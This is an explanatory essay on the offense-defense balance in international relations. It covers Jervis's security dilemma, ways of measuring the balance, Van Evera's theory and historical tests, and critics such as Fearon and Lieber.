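# The offense-defense balance and how it changes as both sides invest more

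## What the offense-defense balance is and how it is expressed

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending against attack. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) gives a simple example. Before cannon and other siege machinery, an army had to take a castle by a long siege or by sending infantry across the moat and over the battlements. Siege weapons made castles easier to take, which shifted the balance toward attack. Early writers applied the idea only to defeating armies and capturing their territory, but researchers now also apply it to cyberattacks, missile defense and other forms of conflict.

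Much of the interest in the balance comes from its possible effects. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that the welfare of states falls and then rises again as attack gets easier. Blagden (2021) opens *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* by asking whether any meaningful balance substantially affects war. Settling these questions requires knowing what the balance is, and writers disagree about that more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

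### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, set the terms that most later writers use. He starts from the fact that no authority enforces agreements between states, so each must look after its own safety. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, and this is the security dilemma. The problem hardly arises inside a country, where householders can bar their windows without alarming the neighbors, but states have few ways to protect themselves that are as harmless.

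Before the First World War, Britain depended on imports and needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. But a navy that can do that can also cut off another country's trade, isolate its colonies and raid its coast. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas for the British "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin." Jervis thinks the British were right that the German navy was an instrument against them, but that they overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to their own ships.

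The security dilemma can set two states against each other even if both want only to keep what they have. A government that knows its own arms are for protection easily concludes that only an aggressor would object to them. Its neighbor's objection then looks like proof of bad intentions, so it builds more arms.

### Jervis's two questions

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

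In his definition, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He names technology and geography as the main things that decide which side has the advantage. Oceans, rivers and mountains help the defender, who can wait on the far side with every available soldier while the attackers cross a few at a time. The advantage matters because it governs how states respond to each other's arms. As an invented example, suppose one dollar of defensive spending offsets two dollars of the neighbor's forces. If a state spends an extra 100 million dollars, the neighbor can restore its old level of security with 50 million, the first state responds with 25 million, and the race dies out after about 200 million in total. If it takes two dollars to offset one, the responses are 200, 400 and 800 million, and they keep doubling.

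Whether offensive and defensive postures can be told apart is a separate question from which has the advantage. If a state can buy protection that is useless for attack, it can become safer without making anyone else less safe. Jervis says that this comes close to abolishing the security dilemma, whereas a defensive advantage only eases it. His test for a purely defensive weapon is that it can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. Fixed forts meet this test, as does the broad railway gauge that Russia adopted, which complicated supply for any invading army and for Russian armies advancing abroad.

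Many weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they must wait for the enemy to come to them, can support an attack. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover its troops. He still agrees with Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, who replied to such doubts that even without a fine line, people could see that some cases were clearly on one side.

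The two answers can combine in any way. Suppose everyone can recognize an offensive weapon, but attacking is much cheaper than defending. A peaceful state may then buy offensive weapons because it cannot afford to protect itself any other way, and its neighbors will have good reason to worry. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, treat distinguishability as a separate channel through which technology can change threats, and use "balance" only for the question of which side has the advantage.

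### Putting a number on the advantage

Lynn-Jones proposed expressing the offense-defense balance as a ratio of investments. In his 1995 example, quoted by Garfinkel and Dafoe, if a state has to invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that invests $1 million and adopts a defensive strategy, the balance is 3:1.

Lynn-Jones later imagined how one might measure such a figure. The US Army would hold a yearly exercise at its training center at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander would hold a given position with a fixed sum to spend on any existing conventional weapons and troops at current prices. An attacking commander would receive more and more money, and the two would repeat the exercise at each level until the attacker won often enough. The threshold could be winning every time, or 70 or 90 percent of the time, as long as it stayed the same from year to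 year. The sum the attacker needed would be the balance. Lynn-Jones did not expect the Army to lend out its best training ground for this, so he suggested a computer simulation instead. Getting a number this way requires fixing the defender's budget, the position and the threshold for winning.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, by Glaser and Kaufmann, gives a definition close to Lynn-Jones's. It divides the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Lynn-Jones's ratio does not depend on the level of spending, so if 3 million dollars is just enough against 1 million, 6 million must be just enough against 2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to the defender's actual deployment, so it can be different against a larger defense. As Garfinkel and Dafoe observe, this makes the balance a function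 of the defender's investment rather than a constant, though Glaser and Kaufmann do not stress it.

Van Evera offers two measures of the offense-defense balance and accepts either. One is the resource advantage that an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquering its target. The other is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer and subjugate a target with comparable resources. His term "offense dominant" can be misleading, because it means only that conquest is easier than usual. Conquest may still be quite hard, and it is almost never easier than defense.

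### What the balance leaves out

Jervis used "advantage" to cover two things: how much defensive spending offsets a given amount of spending on attack, and whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow. Glaser and Kaufmann argue that the gain from striking first, or first-strike advantage, should be a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. The separation seems right, because a state whose bombers sit unprotected on open airfields has a strong reason to use them before it loses them, even if conquest would be expensive.

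The offense-defense balance and the advantage of striking first are still connected, as an example from Van Evera shows. Suppose a surprise attack could turn a 2-to-1 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. If conquest takes a 3-to-1 superiority, the reversal means little, because neither side could conquer the other before or after it. If conquest takes only 1.5 to 1, a state that was open to conquest can conquer its opponent after the attack. A first strike is worth more when attacking is easier in general.

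A claim about the offense-defense balance also has to specify whether the balance is dyadic or systemic. A dyadic balance holds between two particular actors, such as England and France. A systemic balance holds for a typical or idealized pair within a whole system, such as nineteenth-century Europe. The choice between them depends on which factors the balance includes. If it includes only technology, a single value can describe the whole system, because new weapons spread quickly among major powers. If it also includes geography, nationalism, or how skillfully an army uses its forces, the balance differs from pair to pair. Lynn-Jones concluded that scholars should stop looking for "the" balance and accept that they have several theories.

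### The contest success function

Garfinkel and Dafoe relate these definitions to one another using a contest success function, which economists use to study competition. The function F(A, D) gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success may mean the probability of winning, the area of land captured, or the economic value of that land. Each way of expressing the balance can be derived from this function.

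An invented function shows how the readings work. Let success be the probability of winning, and let

F(A, D) = A / (A + 3D).

Success-from-a-ratio measures how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio between the two investments. If the defender invests D, and R is the defender's investment divided by the attacker's, then the attacker invests D/R and the measure is F(D/R, D). If both sides invest 10 million dollars, R is 1 and the attacker's chance of success is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25 percent. If the attacker instead invests 20 million, R is one half and the chance is 20 / (20 + 30), or 40 percent. Van Evera's probability of conquest with comparable resources is a case of this measure.

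Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a given level of success. Against a defender who invests 10 million dollars, the attacker needs 30 million for an even chance, since 30 / (30 + 30) is one half, so the ratio is 10/30, or about 0.33. This is Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio inverted, a change Garfinkel and Dafoe made so that a higher number means an easier attack.

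Ratio-for-success depends heavily on the chance of success required. For a 90 percent chance, the attacker in this example needs 270 million dollars, and the ratio falls to about 0.04. No sum guarantees success, because the formula approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Garfinkel and Dafoe read Glaser and Kaufmann's definition as ratio-for-success with the required chance set at 100 percent, which would make it undefined here. This is a limit of any definition that treats outcomes as all or nothing. Such a definition suits a war in which enough force guarantees victory better than a campaign of cyberattacks, where it makes more sense to describe odds and degrees of damage.

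The two measures can rank two conflicts in opposite orders by how much they favor the attacker. This can happen with the gradual contest described by the function above and an all-or-nothing contest in which the attacker always wins if it spends at least twice what the defender spends and always loses otherwise.

| | Chance at equal investment | Ratio-for-success, even chance | Ratio-for-success, 90 percent chance |
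|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual contest | 25 percent | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| All-or-nothing contest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At equal spending, the attacker does better in the gradual contest, which offers some chance of winning. An attacker who can spend more and wants to be nearly sure of winning would much prefer the all-or-nothing contest. Success-from-a-ratio is therefore the more useful measure for someone worried about an attacker with modest means who is willing to gamble, while ratio-for-success is more useful for someone worried about a rich and cautious one.

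In both invented contests, only the ratio of investments matters, so the results stay the same if both sides double their spending. Real conflicts need not work this way. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in some conflicts, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

### Success at what, and counted in what?

Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offense-defense balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Changing only the objective can reverse the balance. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, except Hawaii. By Jervis's account, Japan could still have taken the Philippines but gone no farther, while an American fleet without fortified bases would have found it harder to cross the ocean and attack Japan. With the same two navies,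 attacking the Philippines was easy but attacking either country's homeland was hard.

A strong defense can also help an attacker keep ground it has already taken. In the First World War, it helped Germany hold the parts of France it had seized at the start, because the British and French then had to attack. The balance also depends on the attacker's aim, most clearly with nuclear weapons. No one can reliably stop them from destroying cities, so an attacker who wants destruction has an overwhelming advantage. But an attacker who wants conquest faces ruin in return, so Jervis counts the result as equivalent to the primacy of the defense.

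The balance also depends on the unit used to measure investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish measures of resources, such as dollars; measures of capabilities, such as the Armored Division Equivalent, a standard unit for comparing ground forces; and measures of the utility that each side gives up. After the 1973 war, some analysts thought that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of the defense. Jervis, who was not convinced, gives the prices at the time as 20,000 dollars for a missile and 500,000 for a tank. If it took ten missiles to stop one tank, the balance would seem to favor the tank when measured in weapons, but the missiles when measured in money, since 200,000 dollars of missiles would stop a 500,000-dollar tank.

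Measuring the balance in dollars has a weakness, because losing the same sum does not hurt every state equally. If a large state must spend $3 billion to overcome a small neighbor's $1 billion, the defender has a threefold advantage in money. But if the large state's budget is $300 billion and the small state's is $10 billion, the attacker gives up 1% of its budget and the defender 10%. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the utility lost is often what matters most to strategy. Utility is hard to measure, which partly explains why most of the literature counts money or forces.

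## The view that an offensive advantage makes war more likely

George Quester stated the view most broadly in *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977), a history of warfare organized around the balance. He argued that easy attack leads to war and empire, and that easy defense lets states stay independent and at peace. A year later Jervis explained why this could hold even among states that don't want to expand. Van Evera then built a full theory on it, describing ten ways that easy conquest leads to war.

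### Why vulnerability discourages cooperation

Jervis starts from Rousseau's story of hunters who have surrounded a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they catch it and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he eats something and the others get nothing. Mutual disarmament is like catching the stag. Every state may prefer it to any other outcome and still arm, because being the only one without weapons is the worst outcome.

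How much a state must trust its neighbor before holding back from arming depends on how bad the worst outcome is, which is being unarmed while the neighbor is armed. In an invented example, a state scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it arms alone and 2 if both arm. If conquest is easy, the worst outcome might score −7. If the neighbor holds back with probability p, holding back scores 4p − 7(1 − p) on average and arming scores 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above 90 percent. If conquest is hard and the worst outcome scores 1 instead of −7, p only has to be above 50 percent. Cooperation then requires much less trust, even though neither state's preferences have become more peaceful.

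Jervis attributes a disagreement between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars to how exposed each country was. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers on every side and feared that revolutions abroad would spread to its own subjects. If it waited until a threat was unmistakable, it might be too late to respond. Metternich, the Austrian chancellor, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states, a doctrine British leaders rejected.

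### Jervis's four worlds

Vulnerability depends partly on whether attack or defense has the advantage. Jervis combines this with a second question, whether states can tell offensive postures from defensive ones, to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Doubly dangerous: states must threaten others to be safe, and peaceful states look like aggressors | A security dilemma exists, but states can often be safe together |
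| Postures can be told apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is tempting; an offensive buildup gives warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves cheaply without alarming anyone |

In the doubly dangerous world, where offense has the advantage and offensive weapons cannot be told apart from defensive ones, a government that wants only to keep what it has will buy the same weapons as one planning a conquest, and may even have to strike first. Its neighbors cannot learn its intentions from its arms. The doubly stable world, where defense has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart, removes both problems. Offensive weapons are an expensive way to be safe there, so a state that buys them probably reveals that it wants more than safety.

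The other two worlds are less extreme. If defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike, one state's arms still alarm its neighbors, but they can restore their safety with a small response. If attack has the advantage but the postures can be told apart, peaceful states can identify a likely aggressor and prepare. This ability is less useful when peaceful states cannot afford a purely defensive posture.

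### How easy conquest leads to war

Van Evera mainly considers whether attack or defense has the advantage. His ten explanations also apply when conquest is hard but governments believe it is easy, because governments act on what they believe.

The simplest explanation is opportunism. Even fairly benign governments are tempted to attack when they can probably win with few losses, and a decisive victory leaves the victim less able to take revenge. Fear also makes war more likely. A state that cannot hold its borders wants better ones, along with raw materials and friendly governments nearby. Its neighbors resist more fiercely because each gain makes the next conquest easier. This defensive expansion can go on for a long time. Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, complained that whenever he returned to the subject of India's defense, the "gateways" Britain had to guard had moved farther from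 India.

Easy conquest also makes timing more important. A state starts a preemptive war to strike before an attack that seems imminent, and a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Suppose a rival is growing from equal strength to a 1.6 to 1 advantage. If conquest takes a 3 to 1 advantage, its neighbor can let this happen. If conquest takes only 1.5 to 1, the neighbor will soon be open to conquest and has a reason to fight now. Van Evera calls such periods windows of vulnerability and the matching chances to attack windows of opportunity. Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death," but he also said that no government would let its enemy choose the moment for a war it thought inevitable.

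An offensive advantage also makes diplomacy harder. When losing a dispute could threaten a state's survival, its leaders care more about winning than about avoiding war. They are more likely to act before others can respond, and then cannot easily back down without humiliation. They plan these moves in secret, so fewer people can point out mistakes. Arms agreements become harder to reach because even a small violation could be dangerous, so each side demands stricter inspection while hiding more. Secrecy can also lead a government to underestimate its opponent and start a war it cannot win.

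An offensive advantage speeds up arms races for several reasons besides the cost of offsetting the other side's forces. If the opening battles will decide a war, a state needs a large army at all times. In 1913 General Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing French army because reservists would take three to four weeks to mobilize, by which time "the affair will already have been settled." Governments that cannot see the other side's forces also prepare for the worst case. As one side and then the other pulls ahead, the race creates periods when preventive war is attractive.

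The last explanation is that easy conquest is self-reinforcing. States buy more offensive forces because those forces work better. They also support reckless allies whose defeat they cannot accept, which lets those allies take greater risks, and attackers can overrun a country before its allies arrive. Van Evera concedes that states that fear a domino effect come to each other's aid more readily, which makes conquest harder, but he thinks the self-reinforcing effects outweigh this.

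The political scientist James Fearon has argued that an offensive advantage should make states more careful to avoid war, because it raises the risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have given easy conquest as a reason for caution. This reply addresses what leaders said in crises, but it is weaker on wars that no one seriously considered, because governments leave fewer records of those.

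### Europe since 1789

Testing the theory requires deciding when conquest was easy. Van Evera asks whether weapons, doctrine, deployments, geography and the popularity of governments favored attack, how strongly outside powers opposed would-be conquerors, and whether defensive alliances worked. He asks separately what leaders believed about each. He then combines the answers, giving each factor roughly the weight that standard histories give it.

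His overall scores for the great powers run as follows.

| Period | Who conditions favored | Who leaders thought they favored | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | In between | In between | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
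| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war correlates loosely with the real offense-defense balance and closely with the perceived balance. This difference comes entirely from 1890–1918, the only period in which his scores for the two balances differ. He estimated the scores himself, knowing when the wars had happened, so the close fit deserves some caution.

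In the first warlike period, the offensive advantage came from a new kind of army. Eighteenth-century armies depended on long supply lines and could not safely leave a border fort behind them. Revolutionary France raised such large forces that it could besiege the forts and still send most of its men onward. Its soldiers were also loyal enough to forage without deserting. Leaders overestimated this advantage. At the start of the war of 1792, France, Austria and Prussia each thought its opponents were close to collapse. One Prussian leader told his officers not to buy too many horses because "the comedy will not last long."

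After 1815 the restored monarchies gave up mass armies, which needed popular governments to support them, and Britain stood ready to oppose any power that tried to dominate the continent. The long peace that followed ended with the Crimean War of 1853–56. Van Evera blames the war partly on diplomacy, because Britain and France gave Turkey unconditional support, which worked like an offensive alliance and encouraged Turkish aggression.

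Diplomacy also explains why he scores 1856–71 as favoring aggressors. New rifles and railroads helped defenders, while the return of mass armies helped attackers. But Britain had withdrawn from continental affairs, and Russia, angry at the peace terms imposed after the Crimean War, no longer cared to preserve the balance of power. Outside powers did not seriously interfere when France and Sardinia took Lombardy from Austria in 1859, when Prussia and Austria took Schleswig-Holstein from Denmark in 1864, or when Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

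After unifying Germany, Bismarck built alliances that obliged members to help a partner under attack but not one that started a war. Britain became active again, and in 1875 it joined Russia in warning Germany against another attack on France. The next two decades were much more peaceful. The change is good evidence that deterrence by outside powers matters, though it is weaker evidence about the effect of weapons.

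The years between the world wars are the hardest case for the theory. The defense had the military advantage until the late 1930s, when Germany combined tanks, infantry and a new offensive doctrine. Political conditions helped Hitler even more. The United States had withdrawn from Europe, and the British force sent to France in 1939 had four divisions, compared with 84 French and 103 German ones. Other governments also underestimated what an attack could achieve. This made them less likely to strike in a panic, but it also made German expansion seem less frightening, so they did less to stop it, which helped make conquest easier. Van Evera doubts that a belief that offense was strong would have prevented war. He thinks the Allies would have resisted Hitler sooner, but that one of the early crises would probably have led to a war in which they moved first.

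After 1945 the United States took over Britain's role in Europe, and nuclear weapons gave defenders a further advantage. To conquer a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy so much of its arsenal that it could not inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Warheads are small, light and cheap enough that a defender can keep some safe. Van Evera thinks both superpowers recognized this only slowly and competed harder than they needed to.

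The pattern of which states started wars also fits the theory. Prussia, later Germany, had exposed borders and tempting opportunities to attack. By Van Evera's count, it started the major wars of 1864, 1866, 1914 and 1939, and shared responsibility for 1870 with France. Britain and the United States, which were protected by the sea, joined several European wars but started none, although Britain shares the blame for Crimea. Van Evera knows of no rival theory that explains the rise and fall of war across the whole period. Germany's record alone is weaker evidence, since its late industrialization or its culture might explain its conduct.

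### The cult of the offensive before 1914

The argument that beliefs about the offense-defense balance matter relies most on the years 1890–1918. The name "cult of the offensive" comes from two 1984 articles, Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* and Jack Snyder's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*. Both argue that Europe's armies greatly overestimated the power of attack and that this helped cause the First World War.

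By 1914 defenders could fight from trenches behind barbed wire, with machine guns and accurate, fast-firing rifles. Railroads let them bring reinforcements to a threatened point faster than the attackers could. An invader could make little use of the same lines, because the defenders destroyed track as they retreated and gauges differed between countries. Yet every European power adopted an offensive doctrine. France's Plan XVII of 1913 and Russia's Plan 20 of 1914 both called for rapid attack, and military leaders persuaded politicians and the public that a decisive offensive would win the next war quickly.

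Jervis traces the mistake partly to Bismarck's quick, easy victories, which observers wrongly took as a guide to the future. Napoleon III had wrongly expected to have time to recruit Austria after war with Prussia began. Other governments responded by seeking allies in peacetime, and they raised military spending quickly whenever a rival did. Some leaders, including Sir Edward Grey and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared how a war would turn out, but Jervis says most still expected it to benefit the winner.

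Snyder traces the doctrine to the armies' own interests, which had little to do with whether attacking would work. An offensive plan lets a general staff choose where and when to fight instead of reacting to the enemy, and it helps the staff argue for a larger budget and more independence from civilians. In France, officers also used the doctrine to defend a professional army against politicians who wanted to rely more on reservists.

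These beliefs shaped the crisis of July 1914. An arms race on land since 1912 had convinced German leaders that their position would worsen with time. Germany and Austria tried to present Serbia and its supporters with a fait accompli. Russia and France then mobilized early for fear of being caught unprepared, and Britain and France felt unable to restrain their ally Russia, which planned to defend itself by attacking. Germany discounted British help for France because it expected to win before the help arrived. Van Evera finds nine of his ten effects at work in the crisis, all except a refusal to negotiate.

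In 1914, everyone understood that submarines, mines and coastal guns made it dangerous to attack an enemy fleet in port. According to Jervis, each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself, without the pressure to strike first that drove the armies. The same governments, in the same crisis, acted differently on land and at sea because they held different beliefs about the advantage of attacking. This supports the theory better than the general mood of the time does, although fleets and armies also had different jobs, which may explain some of the difference. Later writers have disputed the claim that Germany's leaders expected a short and easy war.

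### Ancient China and the United States

Van Evera also tests the theory on China between 722 and 221 BCE. In the earlier centuries, many feudal states fought one another with small armies built around chariots, and defenders often won. Tsin and Ch'i, for example, fought three major battles between 632 and 567 BCE, and the defender won each one. Later rulers conscripted infantry, and the two largest states each had more than a million men. Such armies could go around forts, and battering rams and catapults made the forts easier to take. The number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven by the late fifth, and Qin later conquered the rest in nine years.

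War became more savage over the same period. Early custom had restricted fighting to certain seasons and forbidden the killing of wounded enemies, but later armies massacred prisoners. Van Evera considers this a weak test because historians know too little about the period to rule out other causes. His measure is also partly circular. He treats the falling number of states as evidence that conquest had become easier, but frequent war would reduce their number even if each conquest remained difficult.

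Oceans and weak neighbors made the United States much safer than other great powers. In about two hundred years it fought another great power three times, in 1812, 1917 and 1941, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five such wars each by Van Evera's count. American policy also changed with the level of threat. The country kept small forces while Britain held Europe in balance, became active overseas when Britain no longer could, and cut its military effort after the Soviet Union collapsed. Van Evera admits that democracy, or the absence of a border with another great power, might explain its fewer wars equally well. The policy changes are harder to explain this way, because neither condition changed when policy did.

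### Measuring the balance by assuming the best strategy

To say that leaders misjudged the balance in 1914, we need a way of knowing what it actually was. Glaser and Kaufmann provide one by assuming that both sides choose the best strategies and forces available to them. The balance then depends on what military conditions allow, so a commander's blunder does not change it.

Suppose a defender has deployed forces worth 10 million dollars. An attacker needs 20 million to take the territory with the best plan, or 40 million with a frontal assault. The cost ratio is 2:1 because it is based on the best plan. It stays 2:1 if the attacker spends 30 million on a frontal assault and loses, or if a careless defender loses to a force worth 10 million. Stephen Biddle objects that how armies use their forces is too important to leave out of the balance.

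Glaser and Kaufmann work out this ratio from five factors:

- **Technology.** Advances in mobility usually help the attacker, who has to move forward, and advances in firepower usually help the defender, who can shoot from cover. The details matter, since railroads improved mobility but mostly helped defenders in 1914.
- **Geography.** Besides natural barriers, distance raises the cost of attack, because an army far from home is harder to supply.
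- **Force size.** Larger armies can fill a whole front and leave no open flank, which favors the defense. Van Evera notes that size had helped attackers in earlier wars by letting them go around forts, until armies grew big enough to cover an entire frontier, as on the Western Front.
- **Nationalism.** People who identify with their state fight harder for it and resist occupation, which makes conquest more expensive.
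- **Cumulative gains from conquest.** If a victor can use captured factories, food or recruits in its next campaign, each success makes the next one cheaper. If holding the territory uses up more than it yields, the advance becomes harder to sustain.

The factors affect one another. For example, strong nationalism also reduces the gains from conquest, because an occupier needs troops to control people who refuse to work for it. An analyst therefore has to examine a particular pair of states, work out a good attack against a good defense, and estimate the cost. Glaser and Kaufmann compare this with net assessment, which military analysts already use to estimate how a war between two particular forces would go. The result would be uncertain, but in their view no more so than other judgments behind governments' defense plans.

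Diplomacy is not among the five factors, although Van Evera relies on it heavily. Leaving it out only slightly weakens the pattern he finds in Europe, because his separate scores for military conditions follow the level of great-power war about as well as his combined scores do. The years 1890–1918 are the large exception in both.

### Arms control and force posture

If easy conquest causes war, governments can reduce the risk by making conquest harder. Van Evera recommends defensive military postures, agreements that limit offensive forces, and defensive alliances. He thinks American guarantees have helped keep the peace in Europe and Asia, and that withdrawing them would raise the risk of war.

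Where a state places its forces can matter even when its weapons stay the same. Between 1939 and 1941, Stalin moved most of the Red Army forward from its strong positions on the Stalin Line into newly seized territory. This put the troops in a better position to attack Germany but also made them much easier for Germany to attack, as Hitler's invasion showed. According to the theory, states should avoid such deployments because they make both sides less secure.

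The theory supports arms control that limits the types of weapons and where armies put them, as well as their number. Equal cuts that leave both sides with mainly offensive forces could preserve the fear of surprise attack. With nuclear weapons, the aim is to protect each side's ability to retaliate, so weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles before launch are the most dangerous. The theory also suggests that such agreements are hardest to reach when they would do the most good, because when attack has a large advantage, a little cheating matters more and governments are less willing to admit inspectors.

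Alliances create another difficulty. After the First World War, France promised to protect countries in Eastern Europe, which it could do only by attacking Germany from the west. An army capable of that would also have threatened Germany when no ally needed protection. Jervis describes a possible compromise in which France could defeat Germany while most German forces were fighting in the east, but not when they were all at home. He considers this very hard to achieve because states plan cautiously and neither side would be content with so narrow a margin.

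Van Evera accepts that peaceful states sometimes need offensive forces. Such forces can strengthen deterrence if the aggressor knows that it provoked the other side's hostility, knows that the other side has no basic wish to expand, and cannot destroy the forces by striking first. He thinks these conditions are seldom all met.

Van Evera considers mistaken beliefs a more urgent problem than real offensive advantages. By his count, unprovoked aggressors have overrun a great power only twice since 1789. Both times the victim was France, which soon recovered its independence. Great powers have fallen six times to enemies they had provoked, usually through aggressive efforts to escape exaggerated dangers. Better information could correct such fears, but Van Evera says their causes remain obscure and offers no firm remedy. Snyder's account of 1914 suggests that it would help to have civilians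 who can question military plans and who do not rely on the army alone to judge whether an attack would succeed.

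## The view that the balance cannot be measured or does not explain war

The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed the concept of an offense-defense balance in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) and doubted that anyone could determine the overall balance from a period's weapons and doctrines. Other critics accept that some balance exists but deny that it has much to do with why states fight. Their objection would hold even if the balance could be measured.

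### Definitions that do not match

Scholars define the balance in several ways and also disagree about what shapes it. On the narrow view, only technology counts, because it is the one factor that most states share. On the broad view, geography, the size of armies, diplomacy and domestic politics also count. Some scholars apply the balance to whole wars and others to single campaigns.

A period's score depends on which factors a scholar counts. Van Evera's score for Europe between 1856 and 1871 rests largely on diplomacy. A scholar who looked only at rifles and railroads could score the same years as favoring defenders, without either scholar getting any facts wrong.

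Blagden replies that the disagreement has limits. Nearly everyone treats the balance as a matter of degree and as distinct from a state's power or skill. Garfinkel and Dafoe's contest success function also lets researchers convert some of the definitions into one another. This is enough for a single study that states its definition and keeps to it, but not for combining the results of studies that use different definitions.

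Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objects most to counting diplomacy as part of the balance. Saying that defensive diplomacy prevents war comes close to saying that war is less likely when states try to avoid it. States may also change their diplomacy in response to weapons. If governments fear that attack has become easy, they may work harder to restrain one another, so a technological shift toward attack could produce peace. If they think defense is strong, as many did in the 1930s, they may let an aggressor grow. Counting the restraint as a "defensive advantage" would hide the fact that it was a response to weapons that favored attack.

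Fearon adds that the historical review in Van Evera's 1984 dissertation relies almost entirely on diplomacy for its explanations. Van Evera's 1998 article partly addresses this criticism because it scores military conditions separately.

### Weapons that help both sides

Keir Lieber, a political scientist, argues against the theory in *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) and *War and the Engineers* (2005). He rejects the usual rule that mobility helps the attacker and firepower the defender. As Blagden recounts the argument, defenders also need mobility to rush reserves to a threatened point, retreat in good order and counterattack. Attackers need firepower to break a line before reinforcements arrive and to suppress the defenders during the advance. John Mearsheimer has similarly argued that it is unclear whether faster armored forces favor the attacker.

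Lynn-Jones answered this kind of objection in 1995 by arguing that the balance depends on whether a technology makes attacking easier relative to defending. This does not require classifying weapons as offensive or defensive, because a weapon that both attackers and defenders use can still help one more than the other. Glaser and Kaufmann's method also avoids classifying weapons, because it estimates costs for a particular pair of states.

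Fearon finds this persuasive for one pair of states, but he thinks problems arise when analysts add up effects across technologies and countries. New weapons and methods usually arrive together, so an analyst has to decide, for example, whether the nineteenth century's gains in army mobility outweighed the effect of breech-loading rifles. The same change may also affect two countries in opposite ways. A weapon that destroys more homes and kills more civilians wherever armies fight may strengthen a dictator's preference for fighting on foreign soil, which makes attack more attractive. The same weapon may favor defense for a democracy if its citizens resist harder when their own towns are burning.

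Glaser and Kaufmann accept the consequence and give up the idea of a system-wide balance. This keeps the balance measurable but considerably limits what the theory can explain, because claims such as "war was common in this period because attack was easy" need a value for the whole system, or at least for most of the pairs of states that might have fought.

### Judging the balance from who won

Fearon thinks that many people confuse the offense-defense balance with the balance of power when they conclude from Germany's defeat of France in 1940 that tanks had given attack the advantage. The Germans had worked out how to use tanks before the French had, which might have helped them just as much if France had invaded Germany. Tanks also dominated the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s, yet analysts at the time judged that the defense had the advantage there, even leaving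 nuclear weapons aside. If tanks would also have favored the defense in the 1930s had both sides used them well, then Germany's strength changed in 1940, not the offense-defense balance.

He thinks the same confusion undermines Jonathan Shimshoni's objection that a clever enough military can nearly always create an offensive advantage. Shimshoni uses "offensive advantage" to mean a good chance of winning, and a clever military could also create a defensive advantage.

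Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this problem by assuming that both sides choose the best strategies, and Fearon agrees that this assumption is right for judging a technology. But to predict what governments will do, he would look at their actual doctrines, since they will fight with those.

He also proposes measuring the balance without assessing weapons, by looking at how all the wars in a region went over fifty years or so, regardless of who won. Long wars of attrition between roughly equal opponents, with small changes of territory, suggest that the defense had the advantage, while short wars with decisive battles suggest that the offense did. Levy had noted that using such a measure to predict whether aggressors win would be circular, but that using it to predict how often wars happen would be legitimate. Van Evera endorses a version of it, the share of territory that changes hands, in a footnote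 to his dissertation but doesn't apply it.

The method is crude. There are too few wars to track the balance from year to year, and the results also reflect anything that makes wars shorter or more decisive, including changes that help attackers and defenders equally.

### Actual and perceived balance

A critic can argue that the real balance, even if measured, would not explain governments' choices, because governments act on what they believe the balance to be. Van Evera's own scores for 1890–1918 seem to support this. Shiping Tang distinguishes the objective balance from the subjective one for this reason.

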